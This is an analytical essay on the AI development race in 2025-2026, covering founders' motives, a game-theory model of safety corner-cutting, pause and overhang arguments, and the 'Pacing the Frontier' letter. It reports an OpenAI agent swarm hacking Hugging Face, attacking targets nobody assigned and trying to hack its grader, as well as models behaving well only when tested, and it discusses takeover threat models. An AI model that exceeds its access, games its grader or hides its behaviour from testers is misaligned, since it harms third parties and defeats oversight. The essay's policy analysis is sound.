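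On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would receive start-up-like pay if the project succeeded. The email includes both profit and the fear of a rival, though the fear of Google comes first. Altman was pitching to a rich man who he knew was afraid of Google, so the email is better evidence of what motivated Musk than of what motivated Altman.

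Musk's words from the following February are more convincing. He told his co-founders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, because he thought its philosophy was "one mind to rule the world". He wrote this while urging them to offer higher salaries, and he was OpenAI's main donor at the time, so acting on his fear cost him money.

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had begun to fear one another. They believed they needed far more money to keep up with Google, and they discussed turning OpenAI into a company, which Musk wanted to control. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, replied that he and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that for the same reason it would be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator. In private notes from that year, Brockman asked himself what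 would take him to $1 billion.

The emails show how a fear of rivals can create a need for profit. The founders believed they had to be at the frontier because they feared Google. Staying there cost more than donors would give, so they turned to investors, who expected a return. OpenAI then had a commercial reason to hurry that would remain even if everyone stopped worrying about DeepMind. Brockman's note suggests that some founders also wanted the money for themselves. The lawyers on each side chose these passages to help their own case, but the fear of Google appears in too many of them, over too many years, to have been invented for the court.

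None of this shows that the fear was justified. Hassabis has never built anything like an AGI dictatorship, and NPR lists him among the leaders who largely agreed with Amodei's call to slow down in September 2026. But he made no specific commitment, and he might have said the same even if he hoped to win the race.

### Careful people at the frontier

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because, according to NPR, they wanted a more safety-focused approach. In their letter to investors, the founders say they started the company "in large part" to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). They argue that somebody will build transformative AI whatever they do, so it's better if careful people are among the leaders. A leading developer can study the most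 capable models, which outsiders often can't. It can show that safeguards are affordable, which gives rivals less excuse for leaving them out. Governments that would ignore a small research institute will also listen to it.

The argument is respectable, but almost every founder in the field could have made it. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI, and Musk founded xAI because he distrusted OpenAI too. Each new company gave the others one more competitor. Memorandum, a newsletter, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that a unilateral commitment made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Memorandum finds this coherent, but observes that everyone in every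 arms race has said it. Kaplan and each of his competitors may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, and the result could still be a race that all of them regret.

The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic has made its rivals move faster. Anthropic says it had a version of its AI model, Claude, ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back for fear of starting a race. OpenAI started one anyway when it released ChatGPT that November, which supports the view that the race would have happened without Anthropic. But in 2026 Anthropic took the lead in tools that write software, and OpenAI spent much of the year catching up. Brockman told Perez's interviewer that OpenAI "wasn't even in the conversation" at first and then focused on getting the work done. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

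A simple calculation shows what the two sides would need to settle. Suppose two developers are racing, and whichever wins has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful third developer joins. It is equally likely to win, and its own chance of causing a catastrophe is 5%. If the others carry on as before, the total risk falls to 15%. If they respond by cutting corners until their own risk is 30%, the total becomes

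1/3 × 5% + 2/3 × 30% ≈ 22%,

so the newcomer has made things worse although it behaved well. The break-even point is 27.5%. Defenders of Anthropic have to show that its example and research outweigh the extra pressure, and critics have to show the reverse. Nobody has good measurements of either. The founders' sincerity doesn't help, because the calculation comes out the same whether they joined for safety or for money.

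### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how much racing teams would reduce safety precautions. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

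A team's payoff is 1 if it builds an AI that works and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. If another team builds an AI that works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability matters. When µ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much ground as separates the weakest possible team from the strongest.

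Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If they choose the same safety level, each wins half the time. Both have chosen 0.8, and one is considering lowering its level to 0.79.

- Its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth s × e = 0.8 more than losing, so it gains 0.008.
- It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now 0.01 more likely. This costs it 0.005.

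So the team cuts its precautions, and the other does the same. They stop only when the gain equals the cost, at s × e/µ = 1/n. This gives

s = µ/(e × n) = 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5,

and a 50% chance of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25. If both had kept full precautions, each would have won just as often and the payoff would have been 0.5. The corner-cutting gains neither of them anything, since it leaves the odds of winning where they were.

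Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability and teams that know every team's capability. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams with µ = 1, calculated from the paper's equations.

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 39% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 42% | 10% |

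Lower enmity always reduces the danger, while more teams usually increase it. With an enmity of 0.5, when no team knows any team's capability, the risk is zero for two teams, 33% for three and 60% for five. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents.

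The most surprising result is that the race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that discovers it is weak will take risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut precautions to stay in front. Public rankings of AI models might therefore make a race more dangerous, although Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust one another. Their result covers only information about capability. Knowing that a rival is taking proper precautions might well make the race safer.

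In the middle row of the table, even teams that barely mind losing run a 39% risk of disaster. Weaker teams take fewer precautions than stronger ones in that case, so a team that becomes more careful may let a more reckless one win. It and its rival therefore both keep racing, each for everyone's sake. This is relevant to Anthropic's founders, because the argument for having careful people at the frontier can be correct for each team and still leave all of them taking large risks.

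### Greed and fear in the model

A team's enmity can be high because it wants the prize or because it fears the rival. A company that will go bankrupt unless it wins has an enmity of 1, even if it wishes its competitors well. So does a rich idealist who thinks that the competitor would enslave the world. Both will cut the same corners, but different things would reduce their enmity. The company would need a share of the winnings if it lost. Google already has something like this in its stake in Anthropic, which The Tech Portal values at more than $100 billion. Shares wouldn't satisfy the idealist, who would want some assurance about what the winner will do with its power.

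Fear of the rival is probably the more dangerous motive, at least among people who understand the risk. The payoffs treat a disaster as the worst possible outcome. For an executive who cares mainly about money, losing the race usually means being somewhat less rich, which is far better than being dead, so her enmity should be low. Someone who believes that a rival's victory means permanent tyranny can sincerely put enmity close to 1. Musk's emails about DeepMind suggest high enmity, whereas a typical shareholder's might be 0.1. This comparison doesn't hold if the shareholder doesn't believe in the danger at all, because he will then race even with no enmity.

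In the model, every team has the same enmity and knows exactly how much risk it is running, while real developers disagree widely about the danger. Armstrong and colleagues mention different levels of enmity and uncertain information as possible refinements, but don't work them out. They also exclude teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Precautions in the model always slow a team down, although in practice customers may pay more for a reliable product. The model also has only one prize, which goes to whoever finishes first. The AI market has been very different so far. No company has kept the lead for long, and Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the best closed ones.

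The model is still worrying in 2026 for two reasons. First, if AI can soon build better AI, a small lead might grow into a decisive one, and there really would be a single prize. Second, developers are only a few months apart, so the leader could lose much of its lead by taking precautions. A wait of 60 to 90 days, as in Amodei's proposed law, would use up half to three-quarters of a four-month lead if only the leader had to observe it.

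### Washington and Beijing

Governments can have both motives too. In September 2026, after Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for slower development, Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China on AI and that he wanted "to keep it that way". He also said "very negative forces" were behind the opposition to AI, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. China dismissed the calls as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said confrontation and "malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

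Trump's reason would be a good one if a slower America meant a Chinese victory and if that victory would be very bad. But he had other reasons to want speed. Much of the American stock market depends on hopes for AI, and his administration disliked regulating the industry in any case. His chip policy also fits badly with the idea that he mainly feared China. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip that could help China catch up, to approved Chinese customers if the American government got a quarter of the proceeds. Supporters reply that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That may be true, but the government's cut suggests that money mattered too.

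Amodei more easily combines fear of China with support for a slowdown. He wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, but argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes his plan, in which American developers would first coordinate with the help of democratic governments, which would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

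Chinese officials probably saw this as a request to accept second place. A country that is behind has good reason to reject a slowdown proposed by people who want to stay ahead of it, whatever it thinks of the risks. Guo's reply is weak evidence either way about whether China would accept limits on equal terms, both because of this incentive and because diplomats rarely admit to wanting an arms race.

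### Is China's leadership racing for the same thing?

China is competing in AI. A 2017 national plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the state has since spent heavily on domestic chips. Some Chinese companies have ambitions similar to OpenAI's. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has called AGI his goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that his company would aim for superintelligence. Chinese models are also close enough in capability to American ones to compete on price. Yeni Şafak reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, sells its latest model at half the price of one of Anthropic's best.

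The Chinese leadership's own documents are mostly about getting AI used across the economy. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI, such as a 70% adoption rate for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. It covers factories, hospitals and public services, and it has no deadline for building AGI. Xi Jinping also told the Politburo in April 2025 to orient AI towards applications and to become self-reliant in chips and basic software. A government racing towards superintelligence would be more likely to put its scarce chips into a few enormous training runs than to urge every industry to use AI.

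China may be emphasising applications only because American export controls have left it short of the best chips, in which case its restraint would end when its own chips improved. A secret programme wouldn't appear in a published plan either, but one that could match the Americans would need enormous data centres and many of the country's best engineers, and would be hard to hide for long. On balance, the public evidence suggests that China's leaders want a strong AI industry and independence from American technology, rather than that they are racing to build superintelligence first. That could change quickly if Xi came to believe, as Trump says he does, that whoever wins AI wins everything, and American officials give him a reason to believe it when they repeat it in public.

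The Manhattan Project, which Altman named in his 2015 email, faced the same uncertainty. Many scientists joined because they were afraid that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had learned that Germany was nowhere near one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, then left on the grounds that his reason for working on the bomb had gone. Almost everyone else stayed, some because of the war with Japan and others because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work. The project could now continue without the fear that had led many of them to join.

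## Fear of losing control, as a reason to slow down and as a reason to hurry

Fear led Rotblat to help build the atomic bomb, and fear of losing control of AI makes some people want to build it first and others want everyone to stop. Losing control means that AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. What a frightened person wants to do also depends on their beliefs about how likely a catastrophe is, whether extra time would make it less likely, and who would gain if they stopped.

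Suppose the head of a leading laboratory thinks that carrying on has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. If she pauses and her rivals wait too, the risk falls to 15%. If she pauses and they don't, a less careful developer gets there first and the risk is 30%. Let q be the chance that her rivals carry on. Pausing is safer when

(1 − q) × 15% + q × 30% < 20%,

that is, when q is below one in three. With other beliefs, the limit is very different.

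| What she believes | Risk if she carries on | Risk if everyone waits | Risk if a rival takes over | Pausing is safer if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time helps a little | 20% | 15% | 30% | 33% |
| Time helps a lot | 20% | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| Time doesn't help | 20% | 20% | 30% | never |
| Almost any builder will fail | 95% | 85% | 96% | 91% |

Someone who thinks that more time wouldn't reduce the risk has no safety reason to pause, even at a one-in-five risk of catastrophe. But a developer should pause if she thinks almost anyone who builds the AI will fail to control it, even if a rival will probably carry on, because it hardly matters who builds it. Stopping the rival too would be better still, so people with this belief tend to campaign for a ban.

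### A ban on everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, make the best-known case for a ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The title leaves out a condition. They mean a superintelligence that somebody builds with anything like today's methods and today's understanding. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

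1. Engineers grow AI systems rather than design them. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's answers score well, and nobody can read its aims off the numbers.
2. Rewarding good behaviour doesn't reliably produce the goals that people had in mind. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and their descendants invented contraception.
3. A superintelligence with goals even slightly unlike ours would find other uses for the energy and matter that keep people alive. It wouldn't need to hate anyone.
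4. It would win any conflict, so people couldn't learn from the first serious failure as they learn from a plane crash.

They want a treaty that puts the world's advanced chips in monitored data centres. Nobody could keep more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without inspection. The treaty would also ban publishing research into more efficient AI methods, and governments would have to be ready to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. In the United States, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

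The best reply disputes the claim that the first serious failure would also be the last. If AI becomes more capable in small steps, developers will see weaker systems misbehave and can apply the lessons to stronger ones. Amodei relies on this when he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into building AI well. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that methods which work on a system too weak to take over may fail on one that could. The difficulty is worse if the system knows when people are testing it. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that this is now "just a daily fact" of working with them. A model that behaves well only during tests will pass them and mislead its developers. But developers did notice that models can tell when they are being tested, which is the kind of early discovery that critics of the book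 expect.

Nobody can settle this dispute by studying today's models alone, because it is about whether their successors will differ in kind. But Soares also has an argument for stopping that doesn't depend on near-certainty. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, an issue of Zvi's newsletter, quotes him as saying that some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2% to 20% and others at more than 90%. If engineers disagreed that much about a bridge, he says, the authorities would close it immediately. This is a good reason to distrust the builders' confidence. It is a weaker reason for one country to stop alone, because closing a bridge doesn't usually lead a competitor to open a more dangerous one. A ban that really covered everyone would avoid that objection but would still delay the medicine that Bostrom's patients are waiting for.

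### Buying a year or two

Amodei wants much less than a ban. He believes that a delay of a year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment, which means making AI follow human intentions. He thinks the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time could hardly act or deceive anyone. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would now use the time to run the companies more carefully, test models for longer, and improve interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

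How much a short delay helps depends on how much work is left. Suppose the necessary research will take between zero and ten years, with every length equally likely, and dangerous AI is three years away. Researchers have a 30% chance of finishing in time, and a two-year delay raises it to 50%. If the research will take 30 years, the same delay leaves the chance at zero. Yudkowsky and Soares think the second estimate is closer, so they can accept Amodei's reasons for wanting more time and still consider his plan almost useless.

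Soares's strongest objection is that companies could spend the time on the wrong things. He doubts that security measures and human oversight would help once AI systems were seriously improving themselves. If he is right, a company that spent two years strengthening both would be no safer. On the other hand, AI tools may have made a month of research more valuable than it used to be. One commenter in the same newsletter had thought slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents helped the best alignment researchers. This is one person's impression, but it fits Bostrom's assumption that waiting is most valuable just before the end.

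### Hurrying so that chips do not pile up

Other people share the fear but think a pause would increase the danger. If governments stopped large training runs, factories would still make chips and researchers would still find better methods. When the pause ended, developers could use all the new chips and methods at once, so capabilities would jump and people would have less warning than if progress had been steady. This unused capacity is called an overhang. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman gave it as a reason to prefer that AGI come early, when there would be less spare computing power to cause a sudden jump.

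How much lasting delay a pause causes depends heavily on chip production. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run quadruples every year. If a two-year pause didn't affect the supply of chips, developers would have 16 times as much computing power at the end as at the beginning. They could then make two years of progress in a few months and return to the old trend, so the pause would cause no lasting delay. But companies buy chips to train models as well as to run them, so a pause would reduce their orders. If computing power only doubled each year during the pause, developers would have four times as much at the end. They could quickly make up one year of progress, but the other year of delay would be permanent. How far orders would fall is uncertain, since companies would still need chips to serve customers of their existing models.

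The strongest reply is that the jump is indeed dangerous, so governments should prevent it directly. They could limit chips as well as training, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, or let the largest training run grow only by a fixed amount each year after the pause. On this view, an overhang is a reason to end a pause slowly. But ending a pause slowly requires the same inspectors as the pause itself. A government that lifts its pause because a rival has broken the agreement cannot insist on small steps.

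This affects the choice of rules. According to Diario TI, Amodei prefers limits on models' capabilities to caps on computing power. Companies could therefore keep acquiring chips while one of his thresholds delayed their training. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave only a small overhang, but a threshold nobody could meet for three years might leave a large one.

Altman's later conduct fits poorly with his argument that AGI should come early, while chips are still scarce. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars for new chip factories, which would make chips less scarce. He could answer that there is no overhang if developers use the chips as they arrive. That is true, but it means scarcity was never a very good reason to hurry. His conduct is evidence about how much the argument influenced him, but it doesn't show whether pauses cause jumps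 in capability.

### Keeping a careful developer in front

The other argument for hurrying extends the one Anthropic's founders gave for starting the company: the most careful developer should stay ahead. In his second essay, Amodei explains why he expects rivals to respond by becoming more careful rather than by cutting corners, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that others can adopt them. When someone takes a job there because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

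Amodei also gives reasons not to stop. He thinks authoritarian states must not build transformative AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe otherwise. Zvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he is confident that AI can be safe, or how he would find out that he was wrong. Zvi also suspects that some applicants praise a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. If so, the companies they turn down would be misled into copying whatever sounds good in an interview.

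A lead helps safety only if the leader is willing to give it up. A developer six months ahead could use those months for testing and still finish first. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A leader that waits may soon be second. If it believes the world is safer with it in front, it will have a safety reason not to wait, however careful it meant to be. This is the best reply to the argument because it applies even to a completely sincere developer.

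Commercial pressure makes the problem worse. *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, an article in Homeland Security News Wire, compares the laboratories to Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. The article contrasts this with the molecular biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and did much to keep early genetic engineering safe. The biologists were scientific rivals, but they had far less money at stake.

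Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company in second place can still get others to raise their standards, though less effectively. That weakens the case for being first. A developer close behind the leader could publish the same research and recruit many of the same people, while putting less pressure on everyone else. Defenders of the careful-leader argument therefore have to rely more on the claim that a small lead at the very end of the race might decide who controls the technology.

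### What the laboratories' staff asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Days earlier, people had learned that an internal OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signers wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. They saw a real risk that AI would then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and said that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

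In a single sentence, they ask the US government to back international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down now, and they specify no length of pause, limit on models or date. As thezvi points out, people could sign the request even if they thought a slowdown was premature.

That day a user of the code-sharing site GitHub copied the list of signatories (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). It had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, and the other 18 came from smaller developers and other companies. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. Andrew Trask counted the signers slightly later and, using LinkedIn to estimate each company's headcount, calculated that 9.8% of Anthropic's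 staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The signers are therefore a small minority of the workforce, although many of them are senior.

Seventy signers left public comments, and the table gives the main reason in each. The author sorted and counted the comments, and another reader would sort some of them differently, since many give more than one reason.

| Main reason | Comments |
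|---|---|
| Competition keeps anyone from slowing down alone | 16 |
| Governments, other countries or the public should help to steer AI | 16 |
| People need more time to understand AI or make it safe | 10 |
| It is better to prepare a way to slow down before a crisis | 9 |
| AI is too dangerous, through loss of control, misuse or both | 8 |
| Progress is too fast for society | 7 |
| No clear reason | 4 |

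Most of the commenters assumed there was some danger and wrote about who could act on it. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that no single participant is willing to leave. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to sprint every few months to deal with new risks and will at some point face a problem that takes longer to solve. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, the first and largest stage of building a model, reported that models do more of this work every month and that it seemed prudent to be able to slow down.

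The signers disagreed about when AI should arrive. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a badly planned slowdown could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted a good plan to exist in case anyone tried to slow down. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it suicidal to build things smarter than people without knowing how to keep them under control. As in 2023, a signature alone shows very little about how fast the signer wants AI to progress.

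The comments are a poor guide to the other signers' reasons. Only 6% of signers wrote one, nearly all under their own names, where their employers could read it. Someone who had signed to help their company's reputation would not have said so there.

Soares called the letter "softpedaling" and objected most to the phrase "to realize AI's potential", because AI's potential includes wiping out humanity. He thought "emerging risks" let the public think of today's hacking while the signers had extinction in mind. Zvi accepts that the wording is ambiguous but thinks it had to be, since a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures. The two companies with the most signers then endorsed the letter. Anthropic supported its request outright, and OpenAI said AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it.

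### One colleague leaves and another stays

Jacob Coxon, one of the signers, announced on 8 September that he was resigning from Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that he was leaving the industry. Coxon, 27, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both of racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself.

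His explanation of why people carry on is more useful than the accusation. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish newspaper report, reproduces his thread. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risk, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed nobody else would behave responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this an arrogant gamble that a private company had no business making, and argued that anyone who takes it should be extraordinarily sure no better course exists. He was hopeful about agreements between American laboratories, and thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models.

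Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and Coxon left, although they had much the same fear. This seems to be because they disagreed about what would happen if careful people stopped.

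Coxon told Mills that he would have received the Anthropic shares he gave up in only two months. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so attacking that company was also against his financial interest. But nobody has published the size of the grant he lost, and his announcement made him famous, with more than 115 million views within about a day. He might have left out of temper or ambition, though someone planning a resignation for personal gain would probably have waited for the shares. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, which someone trying to do as much damage as possible would have left out.

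### Amodei's essay and the replies to it

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days later, on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, because a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

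He proposed three steps. Each company should give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic promised to do so whatever the others did. Companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Those governments should then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

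Other industry leaders agreed to rather different things:

- **Sam Altman** agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. He said that the subject had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks.
- **Elon Musk** wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports.
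- **Demis Hassabis** said that "the direction is correct" and that parts of the plan needed more thought, according to White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.
- **Mark Zuckerberg**, Meta's chief executive, suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed a model of its own over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

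White also quotes Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, who supported independent evaluators but wanted companies to spread AI's benefits faster and warned against letting a handful of organisations control it. Only Altman accepted a specific duty. Musk's version would do little about the danger that worried Amodei, because the model that attacked Hugging Face was internal, and withholding a system from customers doesn't stop it from escaping during a test. Musk endorsed the essay in three words and then set aside its main demand, which suggests his endorsement is a poor guide to what his company would do.

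### Five explanations of the warnings

Observers disagreed about why the companies behaved as they did. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes readings of Amodei's essay that range from a marketing ploy before the share sale to a sincere proposal that falls far short. At least five explanations predict different conduct.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
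|---|---|
| Sincere fear | Costly steps before any law requires them, and the same fear in private |
| Freezing a lead | Support from leaders, opposition from those behind, and no delay unless rivals also wait |
| Regulatory capture | Rules that weigh most on small firms and protect large ones from lawsuits and stricter states |
| Publicity | Dramatic warnings in public and calmer talk in private |
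| Share offerings | Warnings that help the sale and fade after it |

Publicity is the easiest explanation to doubt. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, Coxon said that executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press and admit their fear in private. He is only one witness, though he gave up shares before saying this. Hubinger's public admission that Anthropic has no plan is also hard to explain as advertising, because a company that wanted to look powerful would say that its product was dangerous and that it alone knew how to control it. Amodei sometimes comes close to saying that, so publicity may have some influence on his tone.

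The share sale probably affected the timing of Amodei's warning less than sceptics thought. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a listing when his September essay appeared. Eleven days after the shares began trading on 19 November, Amodei published stronger demands and announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model. If the warning had been meant to help sell the shares, he should have lost interest in it by then. Employees still couldn't sell most of their shares, so a warning that lowered the price would have cost them money. But Amodei announced the delay only after investors had bought, so it would help to know when Anthropic decided on it.

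Regulatory capture fits some of the facts. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and keep later competitors out. He also asks who would supervise a regulator with the power to stop AI, a fair question that Amodei says little about. But the details of the proposed law differ from what Yandle's theory predicts. Diario TI reports that it would apply only to frontier developers and exempt smaller companies. Amodei also wants to let individual states make stricter rules and to keep companies liable for the harm they cause. An established company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points. The law would still burden a small company that grew into a frontier developer, so Le Pogam's complaint applies more to future rivals than to present ones.

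The wish to freeze a lead is harder to rule out as a motive. Three-quarters of the letter's signers worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, which Alberto regards as well ahead of the rest. Zuckerberg, whose company was behind, was the least enthusiastic of the industry leaders. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China, which would preserve the American lead during a slowdown. Yet 253 of the signers worked for Google or Meta and would have lost if the companies' ranking had been frozen. People who worry about AI are also more likely to apply for jobs at Anthropic, which is another explanation for its higher share of signers.

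Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence against this explanation. A company that wanted to preserve its lead would have waited for the others to agree, but Anthropic postponed its next model without an agreement and held back general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site hostile to Amodei's plan. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when rivals are so close. It is more than publicity would require, though small next to the extra year or two that he says is needed.

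Sincere fear is the best explanation for the conduct, but it doesn't explain all of it. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes the voluntary measures as experiments and makes no permanent commitment to them. Zvi writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access of an employee, because both have trade secrets to protect. White reports that Anthropic declined to submit one of its newest models, Claude Mythos 5.1, to the British government's AI Security Institute for testing. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a company motivated only by fear would want as many competent testers as it could get. Most likely, Amodei is afraid but also unwilling to give up Anthropic's place at the front, partly because he thinks the world is safer with Anthropic there.

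Robert O'Callahan, a Google software engineer who signed the staff letter, rejects the search for hidden motives. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), he writes that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believes everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He suspects that people who talk about regulatory capture or hype are partly frightened themselves, since it would be disturbing if the signers meant what they said. His testimony about himself and his friends deserves some weight, but it covers only a few of more than a thousand signers, and a sincere signer's friends may be more sincere than average. He is also guessing at the critics' hidden motives, which is what he objects to when they do it.

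He does better when he turns to the arguments, where his points don't depend on why he signed. He asks people who want to win the race with China where the finish line is, and whether they expect to control something far more intelligent than they are. To those who say China would cheat, he answers that it has the same interest in staying in control, and that its leading companies publish their models, so outsiders would notice if they stopped. Stopping would show that a company had something to hide, but not what it was training.

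Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would welcome an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer and country. His answer would separate his fear from his wish to stay ahead more clearly than anything he has done so far. His objection about authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause, so if he still said no, he would be relying on AI's benefits and on his confidence that people can build it safely. Neither is a reason for Anthropic in particular to be in front.

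## Jobs, fairness and consent: what workers, the public and researchers want

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a survey in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. Many members of the public who want AI to slow down worry about something more immediate than extinction. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota quoted in the article, is most concerned about jobs, including his own, and imagines driverless trucks running on the interstate at all hours.

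The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, carried out that survey. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought the pace was too fast. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to protect workers. Only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

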